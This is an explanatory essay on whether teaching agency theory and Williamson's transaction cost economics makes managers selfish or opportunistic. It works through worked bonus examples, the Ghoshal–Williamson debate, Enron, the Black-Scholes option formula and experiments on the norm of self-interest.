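# Does teaching that people are opportunists make them opportunists?

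## What do agency theory and transaction cost economics assume about people?

Agency theory and transaction cost economics are economic theories about relying on other people. Economists developed both mainly in the 1970s, and business schools now teach them to future managers. In agency theory, a principal (shareholders, say) delegates a task to an agent (a manager) who has different interests and knows things the principal does not. The theory is about how to get the agent to act for the principal. Transaction cost economics is the work of Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. It explains why some dealings take place inside firms and others in markets. In both theories, some people act selfishly, such as the manager who spends shareholders' money on himself and the supplier who breaks a promise when doing so is profitable.

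Since the 1990s, critics, most famously the management scholar Sumantra Ghoshal, have argued that teaching and applying agency theory and transaction cost economics makes people behave as badly as the theories assume. People have since raised a similar worry about AI systems, which learn from text that often depicts AI as dangerous. Judging the original criticism requires knowing what the two theories assume about people, and those assumptions vary even within a single author's work.

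### Principals, agents and agency costs

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, could not be expected to watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) open *Theory of the Firm* with that passage and build a theory on it. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If both are "utility maximizers", meaning that each chooses what he or she most prefers, there is good reason to think the agent will sometimes act against the principal's interests.

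Jensen and Meckling's main case is a founder who owns and runs a firm. Besides profit, he enjoys a pleasant office, a bigger computer than the firm needs, gifts to charity, and the "love" and "respect" of his employees. As sole owner, he pays for all of it himself. Once he sells 5 percent of the shares, each dollar the firm spends costs him only 95 cents. Suppose a grander office costs the firm $1,000 and is worth $960 to him. He would turn it down as sole owner but take it after the sale, because his share of the bill would then be $950. His incentive to spend this way grows as his stake shrinks. Jensen and Meckling suspected that a manager with a small stake does more damage by not bothering to look for new ventures than by spending on perks.

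They call the total damage "agency costs" and add it up from three items:

- monitoring costs, which the principal pays to limit what the agent does (audits, budget rules, pay schemes);
- bonding costs, which the agent pays to guarantee good conduct;
- the residual loss, meaning whatever the principal still loses after all that.

Investors expect the founder to get himself a grander office, so they pay less for the shares, and he bears the whole expected loss. He therefore has his own reasons to accept an auditor, though no one in the example lies.

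The problem persists because the principal cannot see everything. Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025) distinguish two kinds of private information in their review, *Agency Theory*. Before the contract, the agent may hide what sort of worker he is ("adverse selection"), so employers use interviews, references and trial periods. After the contract, the agent may hide what he does ("moral hazard"), so employers watch him or pay for results.

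### A worked example

Take the simplest case of paying for results. A principal can see whether a project succeeds but not whether the agent worked hard on it. Hard work costs the agent 10, counted in money, and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The principal offers a bonus B for success and nothing extra for failure. An agent who cares only about his own average payoff compares 0.8B − 10 with 0.5B, and works hard if

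0.3B ≥ 10, so B must be at least about 33.

Now suppose the agent also cares how things turn out for the principal, and values the principal's success at 20. Success is then worth B + 20 to him, and he works hard if

0.3(B + 20) ≥ 10, so a bonus of about 13 is enough.

The effort is still hidden and the odds are the same. If s stands for the value the agent puts on the principal's success, the general condition for the bonus is B ≥ 10/0.3 − s. The self-interest model, which assumes that people care only about their own payoff, affects this condition only by setting s to zero. Each one-unit increase in s lowers the required bonus by one unit, and an agent with s above about 33 needs no bonus.

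The difference matters a good deal to the principal. Suppose success is worth 100 to him. With a self-interested agent, he averages 50 without a bonus and about 53 with a bonus of 33, so he gains little by offering it. If he could see the agent's effort, he would pay 10 for it and keep 70. Hidden effort therefore costs him nearly 17, all of which goes to the agent as pay beyond the cost of the work. With the agent who cares, he averages about 69 with a bonus of 13.

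Even an altruistic agent will not work hard for nothing, though. Jensen and Meckling (1994), in *The Nature of Man*, argued that an altruist is still not a "perfect agent", because altruists have causes of their own. Mother Teresa cared for the poor of Calcutta, but she would probably not have worked as devotedly for an employer who wanted to save whales or make computers. Jensen (1994), in *Self-Interest, Altruism, Incentives, & Agency Theory*, concluded that making people more altruistic would not solve agency problems. The arithmetic partly supports him, since the problem survives a fair amount of altruism, but it also becomes much cheaper to manage.

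### Two meanings of self-interest

Jensen uses "self-interested" in a very broad sense. In *The Nature of Man*, he and Meckling describe people who care about "almost everything", including honour, love and the welfare of others, and who will always trade a little of any good thing, honesty included, for enough of another. Jensen and Meckling reject the narrower picture of someone who wants only money: "People do not behave this way." They say economists use that picture mostly because it is easier to model.

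The broad version is hard to dispute, perhaps too hard. Jensen treats choosing what seems better to oneself as part of the definition of purposeful action, so no act of generosity could count as evidence against it. Critics object to a much stronger claim, the narrow version in which s is zero, and people still summarise the theory that way. Zhang and Papagiannidis list among its assumptions that the parties are "self-interested, prioritising personal gain", which leaves out motives like the founder's wish for his employees' love. Below, "self-interest" has the narrow meaning unless the text says otherwise.

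### Williamson's opportunism

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why a firm makes some things itself and buys others, and transaction cost economics grew out of that question. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) bases his answer on investments that have little value outside one relationship. For example, a supplier might build a press that stamps doors for a single car model. Before he builds it, the car maker can choose among many suppliers. Afterwards the two depend on each other, because the press is of little use to anyone else. Their contract has gaps because nobody can foresee everything, a limit usually called "bounded rationality". If steel prices then double or the car sells badly, each side has a chance to take advantage of the other. Where that danger is serious, Williamson predicts that the car maker will own the press shop rather than buy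 the doors.

The prediction depends on an assumption about character. In *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993), Williamson points out that a general promise to share information and cooperate would make gaps in a contract harmless if people could be relied on to keep it. He therefore assumes opportunism, which he defines as "self-interest seeking with guile". This includes lying, cheating and stealing, and also keeping to the letter of an agreement while violating its spirit.

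Opportunism goes further than self-interest. Klein (2006), in *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?*, recalls Williamson's 1985 distinction: merely self-interested people disclose their position candidly when asked and keep their agreements, while opportunists make "calculated efforts to mislead". A self-interested man selling a used car asks the highest price he can get but admits that it was in a crash if the buyer asks, whereas an opportunist denies it. Klein, an economist who works in this tradition, thinks the distinction now confuses more than it clarifies, because economists have come to treat lying as one more form of self-interest. Joe Mahoney objected in a comment under Klein's post that people who break the rules call for many more safeguards than people who merely play hard within them. Mahoney's view seems better suited to the question of what teaching does to students,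 because making them tougher bargainers is quite different from making them liars.

Williamson's statements about how common opportunists are are not quite consistent. The economist Hodgson quotes a 1979 footnote in which Williamson says that agents need not all be equally opportunistic. It is enough that the less opportunistic ones are hard to identify in advance, and that even among them "most have their price". By 1993 Williamson was writing that most people go about their business with little or no thought of opportunism most of the time, and that contracts need safeguards to protect a well-socialised majority from a determined minority. In his Nobel lecture, he said that most people do what they say and some do more, but that trouble arises in the exceptions, when something unexpected happens and the stakes are high. One can reconcile these statements by supposing that most people would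 act opportunistically only for a large gain, which daily life seldom offers. Still, "most have their price" implies that nearly everyone is capable of opportunism, not just a "determined minority".

Williamson argued that someone who expects opportunism should price the risk into the deal or, better, give and receive commitments that make cheating unprofitable. He called Machiavelli's advice that a prince should break his word because others would break theirs "very primitive".

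### Description, worst case or simplification

Setting s to zero can mean at least three different things, and much of the disagreement over these theories arises because people have different meanings in mind.

If the assumption is meant to describe everyone, it is a factual claim that can be tested, and Jensen and Meckling themselves thought it was false in its narrow form.

The assumption of opportunism can be a worst case to guard against, which is how Williamson mostly uses it. A man who locks his front door need not think his neighbours are thieves. Williamson draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that sanctions exist so that those who obey willingly do not lose out to those who would not. In the worked example, a bonus of 33 gets hard work from either kind of agent, while a bonus of 13 gets it only from the one who cares. The high bonus leaves the principal with 53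 in either case. The low bonus leaves him with about 69 if the agent cares and about 43 if the agent is selfish. The high bonus is therefore the better choice only if fewer than about 38 percent of agents care, and a principal who never tries the low bonus will not find out how many do.

The assumption can also be a modelling simplification. A theorist drops s to have one fewer unknown and hopes the conclusions hold without it. Some do, since a big enough bonus produces effort whatever s is. But how big the bonus must be depends on s, as the gap between 33 and 13 shows. Klein defends the assumption of opportunism on similar grounds, saying that Williamson was trying to explain contracts, not make a point about human nature.

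The algebra is the same in each case, so a student cannot tell from the symbols which one the lecturer means.

### Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy

The charge against the theories is a version of what the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy, which starts as "a false definition of the situation" and prompts new behaviour that makes it true. The prophet then cites the outcome as proof that he was right all along. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gives the example of a sound bank that fails because a rumour of insolvency sends its depositors running to withdraw their money. The test of such a prophecy is what would have happened had people believed something else, and a plausible story can fail it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reports scant evidence that runs often brought down solvent banks, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, where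 Merton set his parable. The banks that failed there already differed from those that survived. A theory of human behaviour can be self-fulfilling in a looser sense than Merton's. Opportunists exist whatever anyone teaches, so the claim has to be that the theory's spread or use makes them more common than they would otherwise be.

### Five games that measure selfishness

Testing such a claim requires a measure of how selfish people are. Economists mostly get one by having people play simple games for real money, often once and anonymously, so that nobody has a reputation to protect. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences using Experimental Games*, by Camerer and Fehr, is a guide to the method for other social scientists. Five games come up often. The stakes given below are typical, but they vary between studies.

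| Game | Rules and payoffs | What a purely self-interested player does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. | Defects, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. |
| Public goods | Four players hold 20 each. Every unit a player puts in a common pot pays 0.4 to each of the four. | Puts in nothing. All four then keep 20, though they could have had 32 each. |
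| Ultimatum | One player proposes a split of 10. The other accepts it, or rejects it and both get nothing. | As responder, accepts any positive sum. As proposer, expects this and offers the smallest sum possible. |
| Dictator | One player divides 10 as he likes. The other has no say. | Keeps all 10. |
| Trust | The first player holds 10 and may send some of it. The experimenter triples what he sends. The second player returns as much or as little as he likes. | As second player, returns nothing. As first player, expects this and sends nothing. |

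The games do not all measure the same thing. Giving in the dictator game comes closest to measuring the s of the bonus example, since the giver has nothing to gain and no rejection to fear. A generous offer in the ultimatum game may come from kindness or from fear of rejection. Choices in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game are even harder to interpret, because they also depend on what a player expects from the others. Someone who would gladly cooperate with a cooperator may defect because he expects the other player to defect. So if a class of economics students defects more than a class of nurses, the economics students may care less about other people, or they may only think worse of them.

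## Who says these assumptions corrupt managers, and how did economists reply?

Sumantra Ghoshal argued twice that these assumptions corrupt managers. In *Bad for Practice* (1996), he and Peter Moran criticized transaction cost economics and what managers who believe in it do to their employees. In *Bad Management Theories Are Destroying Good Management Practices* (2005), he extended the criticism to agency theory and blamed business schools for teaching both theories. The 2005 article is far more famous, but the argument in the 1996 paper is more careful.

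### How controls could breed opportunism

Ghoshal and Moran open with an old business joke. Two hikers wake at night to find a tiger near their tent, and one reaches for his running shoes. When the other says he can't outrun a tiger, he replies that he only has to outrun his companion. Ghoshal and Moran were more interested in what the man with the shoes takes for granted than in the story's usual use as praise for competition. Once he puts on the shoes, his companion has every reason to run too, and the two can no longer deal with the tiger together.

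Ghoshal and Moran thought that managers who follow Williamson make the same mistake. In his theory, a safeguard works by making opportunism less profitable. They replied that behaviour at work also depends on people's "feelings for the entity", meaning the firm, and that controls from above spoil those feelings. For example, a shop assistant whose employer searches her bag every evening has fewer chances to steal, but she has also learned that he takes her for a thief, and she may feel she owes him less. He cannot tell whether she is honest or only deterred by the search, so he is afraid to stop. If she starts to slack in ways that a bag search does not catch, he will add more controls. Ghoshal and Moran called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They relied mostly on psychologists' experiments on surveillance and motivation.

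The worked example helps to show when controls would backfire. In it, an agent works hard if the bonus B plus the value s he puts on the principal's success is at least 33.3. The example treats s as fixed, but Ghoshal and Moran were in effect arguing that s falls as controls and incentives increase. Suppose an agent starts with s at 40, so he works hard without a bonus, and each unit of bonus lowers s by 1.5 until it reaches zero. Success is again worth 100 to the principal.

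| Bonus | s after the bonus | Bonus plus s | Does he work hard? | Principal's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | Yes | 80 |
| 10 | 25 | 35 | Yes | 72 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | No | 40 |
| 34 | 0 | 34 | Yes | about 53 |

A bonus of 20 makes a hard-working agent slack off. A bonus of 34 gets him to work hard again, but the principal now pays for effort he used to get free, and the agent has become the person the self-interest model describes. If the principal later withdrew the bonus and the agent's goodwill did not return, the agent would slack off, and the principal would take that as proof that the agent had always been selfish.

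The result depends on the figure of 1.5. If each unit of bonus removed only half a unit of s, a bonus would never make this agent work less, although the principal would still be wasting his money. So Ghoshal and Moran's argument holds only if goodwill falls faster than incentives rise. Otherwise, controls are just less effective than they look. Foss and Klein (2005), in *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, complained that Ghoshal and Moran had little systematic evidence for their view, and the complaint seems fair on this point.

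Ghoshal and Moran also had to explain why firms so often do what Williamson predicts, as when a car maker buys the supplier whose press fits only one car. They suggested that specialised investments make work inside a firm cheaper to organise, in which case the car maker might buy even a supplier it trusted completely. Foss and Klein accept that this is possible for specialised skills, but they know of no evidence that it holds for machines. They regard the link between specialised investments and ownership as one of the theory's well-supported predictions.

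### Williamson's case for candour

Williamson answered Ghoshal and Moran in the same issue of the *Academy of Management Review*, in an article subtitled *The Case for Candor*. They replied in *Theories of economic organization* (1996), arguing for "realism and balance" instead.

His defence rests on his earlier point that honest people need protection from a few opportunists whom nobody can pick out in advance. A theorist who states the danger openly helps them get that protection. Klein quotes a passage from Williamson's 1996 book in which Williamson argues that speaking of opportunism prevents "contractual naivete" and invites people to find and reduce the hazards.

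Both sides can gain from protecting the supplier. In *Opportunism and its Critics*, Williamson compares the prices a supplier would quote for the same risky job with and without protection. Without it, the maker of the car-door press must charge enough to cover the chance that the car maker will later force worse terms on him. He can quote a lower price if the car maker agrees to pay for the press in the event that it cancels. Williamson prefers not to call the second arrangement trust. He thinks the word is vague, and that a supplier who has worked out the odds and holds a guarantee does not need to rely on trust.

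Williamson also argued that assuming good faith is dangerous. His main example is the dispute among economists in the 1930s and 1940s over whether socialism could work. Most thought that Oskar Lange, who defended it, had won. Lange named bureaucracy as the real danger of socialism, but he left the subject to sociologists. Williamson calls the neglect of how to control officials an "egregious lapse". If pessimistic theories can do harm, optimistic ones presumably can too. But Soviet planning began years before Lange wrote, so the example is better evidence that his theory was incomplete than that it caused harm.

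Williamson's defence convincingly answers the complaint that his theory slanders people, but not the complaint that safeguards breed opportunism. His point about identification makes that second problem harder. If nobody can tell who the thieves are, the employer has to search every bag. Suppose that 10 of 100 employees would each steal $1,000 a year and that searches would stop them all. The searches would save $10,000 a year, so they are worth having only if they cost the firm less than about $111 a year in lost goodwill for each of the 90 honest employees. Williamson had recognised this sort of loss in 1975, when he wrote about the "atmosphere" of a working relationship, but it played little part in his later theory.

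The two sides also had different safeguards in mind. Williamson's favourite examples are commitments that two firms make to each other, such as cancellation fees, which suppliers don't take as an insult. Ghoshal and Moran were thinking mainly of bosses who supervise employees. Both sides could therefore be right, Williamson about contracts between firms and Ghoshal and Moran about measures such as searching employees' bags.

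Foss and Klein add their own reply to critics who dismiss opportunism because it seldom occurs, for example between firms and their long-standing suppliers. They argue that people seldom see opportunism because they have chosen arrangements that curb it. This is a good answer, but it means that how often opportunism occurs can support either side. If a shop that searches bags has few thefts, the searches may be deterring thieves, or there may have been hardly any thieves to deter. If it has many, the searches may be too lax, or they may have made the staff resentful. To separate these explanations, someone has to change the searches and see what happens to the thefts.

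### A theory of the firm without opportunists

If only opportunism could explain why firms exist, lecturers would have little choice but to teach it, whatever its effect on students. Williamson came close to saying so: "But for opportunism, most forms of complex contracting and hierarchy vanish." Hodgson (2004) argued otherwise in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*. He did not dispute Williamson's view of how common opportunists are or seek to overturn transaction cost economics.

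Hodgson follows an instruction from the principal's mind to the agent's action:

1. The principal forms an intention.
2. He puts it into words, usually as a summary that leaves things out.
3. The agent interprets the words.
4. The agent adapts the instruction to his own purposes, as far as he can without incurring a penalty.
5. He acts, and the outcome may not be the one he was aiming at.

The outcome can differ from the intention at each of the four transitions. Opportunism can enter only when the agent adapts the instruction, and even then he may have other motives, such as a belief that the order is immoral or will damage the company. Hodgson gives the example of a relative, a British personal assistant at an American company, whose boss told her to "post" a one-page document. She thought the boss wanted it mailed to the person named on it, but the boss wanted it put on the notice board.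 Nobody was dishonest, yet the task still went wrong, and a firm has reason to guard against such misunderstandings too.

Even a firm in which everyone was honest would need supervision if people's aims differed somewhat. Hodgson thinks that managers who learn otherwise will do their jobs badly. They will act as a "gendarme" on the lookout for cheats, when much of the work calls for an "educator" who explains things and builds shared aims. The first role can get in the way of the second. Hodgson quotes Sanford Jacoby, who concluded from studies of industry that presuming employees to be opportunists is "fatal to trust", because employees correctly read the controls as a sign of distrust. Catching cheats is also harder when employees know more about the work than their boss does, since he may watch everything they do and still not understand it.

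Hodgson's accusation is milder than Ghoshal's, and easier to believe because it doesn't require that studying Williamson make a manager a worse person. The manager misdiagnoses problems, and he might discipline the assistant over the notice board when he should have spoken more clearly.

Foss and Klein thought that nobody had offered a convincing account of the firm without opportunism. Honest people could share a factory, each owning or renting machines, and develop a common way of working without having a common employer. Hodgson grants that shared understanding can also grow in markets and networks. He has therefore shown that honest people would still have problems with their contracts, but not that a firm would always be the best solution. Foss and Klein accept that some transaction costs come from the difficulty of communicating rather than from bad incentives.

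Foss later moved some way towards the critics. In *Moving Opportunism to the Back Seat* (2016), he and Weber gave the main role to bounded rationality, tracing costly conflicts inside firms to people's biases and the different ways they frame a situation. Lumineau and Verbeke's reply, *Let's Give Opportunism the Proper Back Seat* (2016), welcomed the attempt and observed that scholars had credibly criticised the opportunism assumption for several decades without making much progress on an alternative. Opportunism therefore looks less indispensable than Williamson claimed, though a lecturer who wanted to leave it out would have no agreed replacement.

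### Ghoshal's argument from physics to Enron

Ghoshal died in 2004, and *Academy of Management Learning & Education* published his article the following year with comments from other scholars. In the article, he tries to explain how business schools came to teach such gloomy theories.

1. Business scholars wanted the standing of natural scientists, so they looked for causes and laws of the kind that physicists find. Ghoshal borrowed a phrase from the economist Friedrich Hayek for this, "the pretense of knowledge".
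2. Explanations of that kind leave out intention. A physicist does not ask what a falling stone wants. But people can be right or wrong only in what they choose to do, so scholars who ignore intention have no place for ethics either.
3. A theory of management still needs some assumption about what moves people. Scholars adopted a pessimistic one, which Ghoshal traced to a strand of liberal thought that he associated with Milton Friedman. On this view, the main problem of social life is to limit the damage that imperfect people do.
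4. Business schools taught the resulting theories as science. Students learned that shareholders cannot trust managers unless stock options align their interests, and that managers must in turn watch their staff closely.
5. Managers absorbed this and acted on it. The sun takes no notice of what astronomers believe about it, but managers learn what professors believe about managers, and it can alter what they think is normal or permissible.

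Ghoshal's argument is weakest where it links the methods of physics to pessimism about people, because scientific methods do not require a low view of them. The dictator game, for example, is a controlled experiment that can measure generosity as easily as greed. Lex Donaldson made a similar objection in his comment, *For Positive Management Theories While Retaining Science*. He shared Ghoshal's dislike of theories that assume the worst of managers, and had helped to develop "stewardship theory", in which managers want to serve the firm well. But he thought the remedy was better science, including tests of more hopeful theories. If Donaldson is right, business schools could correct their view of people without giving up scientific methods.

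The rest of the article combines the claims that the theories are false, that they predict badly and that they harm conduct. Each claim needs different evidence.

The claim that the theories are false holds if the self-interest model is meant to describe everyone, a view even Jensen and Meckling rejected, but it doesn't hold against Williamson's assumption that a minority of people are opportunists. Ghoshal's position is also in tension with itself, because a theory that becomes true because it is taught cannot stay false. He could reply that agency theory was false when business schools began to teach it and became truer as managers changed. But then its predictions should have improved over the years, which is hard to reconcile with his second claim.

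Ghoshal argued that agency theory predicts badly, citing two reviews of research on company boards that Dan Dalton and colleagues published together in 1998. Agency theorists commonly recommend that outsiders sit on the board, because managers will not police themselves. They also recommend that the chief executive not chair the board, because he would then lead the body that supervises him. Dalton and colleagues pooled 54 studies of board composition and 31 studies of the chairman's role, and found no systematic relation between either arrangement and a company's financial performance.

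That counts against the claim that these reforms raise profits, but it is weaker evidence against the theory behind them. Outside directors are agents too. If the chief executive picks them and they own few shares, a self-interested director has little reason to ask hard questions, so agency theory itself could explain the result. Companies also choose their boards. Suppose that a careful founder does best with a board of colleagues and a reckless one needs outsiders. If both choose well, the two kinds of board may go with equal profits, even though either company would do worse with the other's board. This second explanation assumes that companies choose well, and Foss and Klein admit that economists usually assert, rather than demonstrate, that the arrangements firms choose are efficient.

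Neither review is evidence about teaching. Dalton and colleagues compared companies' boards with their profits, not managers who had studied agency theory with managers who had not. They could have found the same result whether business courses made students more honest or less. The reviews also don't test transaction cost economics, because Williamson's main prediction is about which activities a firm owns.

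To support his claim about conduct, Ghoshal cited the corporate scandals of the time. Enron, a Texas energy company, had collapsed in December 2001 after its managers hid debts and losses in outside partnerships. Many business schools responded with more courses on ethics. Ghoshal thought they could do more to prevent another Enron by dropping some of the courses they already taught.

Enron fits his story in several ways. Jeffrey Skilling, its chief executive for part of 2001, had an MBA from Harvard, and Andrew Fastow, its finance chief, had one from Northwestern. The company paid its executives heavily in stock options, most of its directors were outsiders, and a former dean of Stanford's business school chaired the audit committee. But an agency theorist could cite Enron as evidence for the theory. Fastow ran partnerships that did business with Enron, made at least $30 million from them,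 and knew far more about them than the shareholders did. The board had waived the company's code of conduct so that he could run them. He looks like the agent the theory describes, with private information and interests that differed from those of his principals, who failed to monitor him.

The Enron example has no comparison group. Ghoshal picked Enron because it had failed, and plenty of companies run by MBAs did not commit fraud. Bernard Ebbers, who ran the telecoms company WorldCom until shortly before its even larger accounting fraud came to light, had a degree in physical education. To connect the teaching with the fraud, one would need to know how Skilling and Fastow would have behaved without business school, or at least whether managers with their training cheat more often than similar managers without it. Enron does show that outside directors and share-based pay are not enough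 to prevent a disaster, but hardly anyone claimed they were.

### Do business schools have that much influence?

The other commentators disagreed about how much blame the theories deserved. Jeffrey Pfeffer, who was making a related case that year with Fabrizio Ferraro and Robert Sutton, accepted that the theories were bad and asked why they persisted. Donald Hambrick was more sceptical, as the title of his comment suggests: *Just How Bad Are Our Theories?* There are good reasons for doubt. Adam Smith was complaining about company directors two centuries before Jensen and Meckling wrote, so managers do not need a course in agency theory to put themselves first. Students also spend only a small part of a degree on the theory, then work for decades among colleagues and bosses with views of their own.

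Rosabeth Moss Kanter discussed the demand for such theories in *What Theories Do Audiences Want?* Her question raises the possibility that Ghoshal had cause and effect partly reversed. Investors who wanted more power over managers in the 1980s had an obvious use for a theory in which managers waste shareholders' money. Their growing power could have changed how managers behaved and also made agency theory popular. The behavior and the theory would then have spread together even if teaching had no effect on managers.

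The causes of the growth in stock options are hard to separate. Ghoshal treated options as a product of agency theory, which does recommend tying managers' pay to shareholders' interests. But in 1993 the United States Congress limited the tax deduction companies could claim for top executives' pay to $1 million each, with an exception for pay tied to performance. That gave companies a financial reason to grant options whatever their managers had studied. The exception itself fits agency theory well, so the theory may still have influenced pay through lawmakers and company boards. In that case, even managers who never took a business course could work under pay schemes designed for selfish agents.

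Few economists who study organisations answered the critics. Foss and Klein, writing in the year Ghoshal's article appeared, suspected this was partly because a serious answer would mean questioning basic features of economic modelling. Though sceptical, they thought the critics' work on motivation was a promising place to start, because it is easier to change what the people in a model want than how they think. In the bonus example, that would mean estimating s and checking whether it changes before setting it to zero.

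## How could a theory about people make itself true?

Ghoshal wrote that managers absorbed bad theories and acted on them, but he said little about how this happens. Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton tried to explain it the same year, in *Economics Language and Assumptions* (2005). They proposed three routes by which the self-interest model could produce self-interested behaviour:

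- Institutions: managers and lawmakers design pay schemes, rules and markets for self-interested people, and the designs then reward people for being self-interested.
- Norms: people learn from the theory that self-interest is normal and sensible, and behave accordingly.
- Language: economic words lead people to treat a situation as business when they might otherwise have treated it as, say, a favour to a neighbour.

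The routes can work separately, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A worker who has never heard of agency theory will still respond to a bonus, and a student who learns that selfishness is normal may act selfishly even where nobody offers a bonus.

### Institutions built on the theory

Suppose a furniture shop pays its sales staff a fixed wage, and they pass each customer to whichever colleague knows most about beds or tables. A new manager, who believes that employees work only for their own gain, starts paying each of them commission on their own sales. They stop passing customers on, because doing so now means losing the commission. The manager sees the self-interest he expected, but the staff may care about each other as much as they did before.

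This route is the easiest to believe because it doesn't require anyone's character to change. It is also the least alarming, since the staff might well go back to sharing customers if the shop went back to fixed wages. Ghoshal and Moran thought that commissions and controls also wear away goodwill, but that is a separate question.

Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton thought that American companies had moved a long way from something like a family toward something like a market. Felin and Foss (2008), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, replied that strong incentives bring benefits. They cite studies by Todd Zenger and colleagues in which stronger incentives were associated with more effort, better recruits and better performance. The finding about recruits could support either side. A shop that pays commission attracts people who like commission, so its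 staff may become more self-interested over the years even if no individual changes.

The two sides also argued over LECG, a consulting firm. Felin and Foss cited with approval its founder's favourable account of the firm's incentives. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009), in *How and Why Theories Matter*, answered that LECG's share price fell by 49 percent between the end of 2006 and February 2008, while its peers' rose by 46 percent. The fall in one firm's share price over that period is no better evidence than the founder's account.

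### Option prices in Chicago

Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton's clearest example of a self-fulfilling economic theory has nothing to do with selfishness. It concerns options, which give their owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year. For an option that its owner can use only on its final day, on a share that pays no dividend, the formula is

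C = P·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(P/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

C is the price of the option, P is today's share price, K is the fixed price at which the option's owner may buy the share, T is the time left in years, and r is the interest rate. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The remaining term, σ, is the share's volatility, which measures how widely its price swings. It is the only input a trader has to estimate.

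When a share trades at $100, interest is 5 percent and volatility is 20 percent, the formula gives a price of $10.45 for an option to buy the share for $100 in a year's time. The option's seller can protect himself by holding about 0.64 of a share at first and adjusting the holding as the share price moves. If the formula's assumptions are right, this protection costs him $10.45 whatever the share does, so anyone who can sell the option for $14 makes a safe profit.

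In the exchange's first months, option prices were often 30 to 40 percent away from the formula, which would be $3 or $4 on this option. By 1976–78 the typical gap was about 2 percent, or 20 cents. Marti and Gond (2018), in *When do Theories Become Self-fulfilling?*, report that it was below 1 percent by the mid-1980s. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who reconstructed the history, argue that traders closed much of the gap by using the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, updated weekly. A trader could use a sheet to find two options on the same share, one underpriced relative to the other, then buy that one and sell the other. These trades pushed market prices towards the ones on the sheet.

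Felin and Foss accept that the formula changed prices, but say it did so because it came closer than its rivals to what options were really worth. Ferraro and colleagues reply that it described prices badly at first and that critics found its assumptions unrealistic. They think it won partly because it was convenient. Traders had to estimate only one number, while most alternatives required at least three.

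The early mismatch does not settle the matter, because the formula could have been right and the traders wrong. If Black's sheets had priced the option at $3, traders who believed them would have sold it for $3, spent about $10 covering it, and soon gone broke. So Felin and Foss are right that not just any formula could have taken hold. But the $10.45 price is only correct if traders can buy and sell shares without transaction costs. Those costs were high in 1973, but commissions later fell, so the market moved towards the formula's assumptions as well as its prices.

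On October 19, 1987, American share prices fell by about a fifth in one day, which is practically impossible according to the formula. Since then, traders have charged extra for options that pay out in a crash, and the formula has matched prices less well. MacKenzie suspects that "portfolio insurance", a way of protecting investments that grew out of the same theory, made the crash worse. If so, people's use of the theory made it more accurate at first and less accurate later.

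This case shows that people can move the world towards a theory by using it, but it is not evidence that studying selfishness makes people more selfish. A market price is what traders agree to pay, so once most of them use a formula, prices will be close to the ones it gives. There is no similar reason why a manager who learns agency theory's account of cheating should start to cheat. Traders also found out quickly whether the formula made them money, whereas a manager may never discover that he misjudged his staff.

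### The norm of self-interest

The norm of self-interest combines a belief about what people do with a belief about what they should do. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner tested the first belief in experiments published in 1998. In one, they asked people whether they would give blood, either for payment or for nothing, and how many others would. Payment changed people's own answers less than they expected it to change other people's. In another, people expected smokers and non-smokers to disagree about smoking restrictions more than the two groups did.

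Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021) repeated both experiments with 800 Americans and 799 Britons in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, and the findings held up well. Both groups again overestimated the effect of payment on blood donation, by nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider a medium-sized effect. The overestimates for smoking were larger, about 0.75 and 0.84. But the blood donations were hypothetical. If people exaggerate their own willingness to give blood without payment, their pessimistic guesses about others may be more accurate than they seem.

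Miller argued in 1999 that the belief also acts as a social norm. People feel awkward about campaigning for a cause in which they have no personal stake, and they often give a selfish reason when they do something kind. A woman who volunteers at a hospice may say she does it to get out of the house. Her neighbours then see less generosity than there is, which helps keep the norm going.

None of this shows that economists are responsible. Most people who expect others to be selfish have never taken an economics course, and economists may have picked up the idea from everyone else. To connect the norm with teaching, Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton cited studies in which economics students behave more selfishly than other students. They suggested that training in economics strengthens the belief that self-interest is common and proper, and that students then act on it. But they conceded that "No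 tests of mediation in any of these studies are reported", meaning that none reported testing whether this belief explained the students' behavior.

A test of mediation checks whether one thing affects another through a particular step in between. A researcher would measure students' beliefs and behaviour before and after an economics course, and compare them with similar students taking another course. If the course changes behaviour through the norm, it should change beliefs as well, and the students whose beliefs change most should usually change their behaviour most. Without such a test, researchers can't rule out that economics students behave differently because they understand the games better, or because they were already selfish when they enrolled. There is good evidence that the norm exists, but Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton were conjecturing when they proposed that economics teaching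 changes behaviour through it.

### The Wall Street Game

The best-known evidence that language affects cooperation comes from *The Name of the Game* (2004), by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross. They had 48 American students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. Half were told it was called the Wall Street Game, and half were told it was called the Community Game. The rules and payoffs were the same, yet cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher under the Community name. People who knew the students failed to predict who would cooperate. In a second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, the name also had a strong effect.

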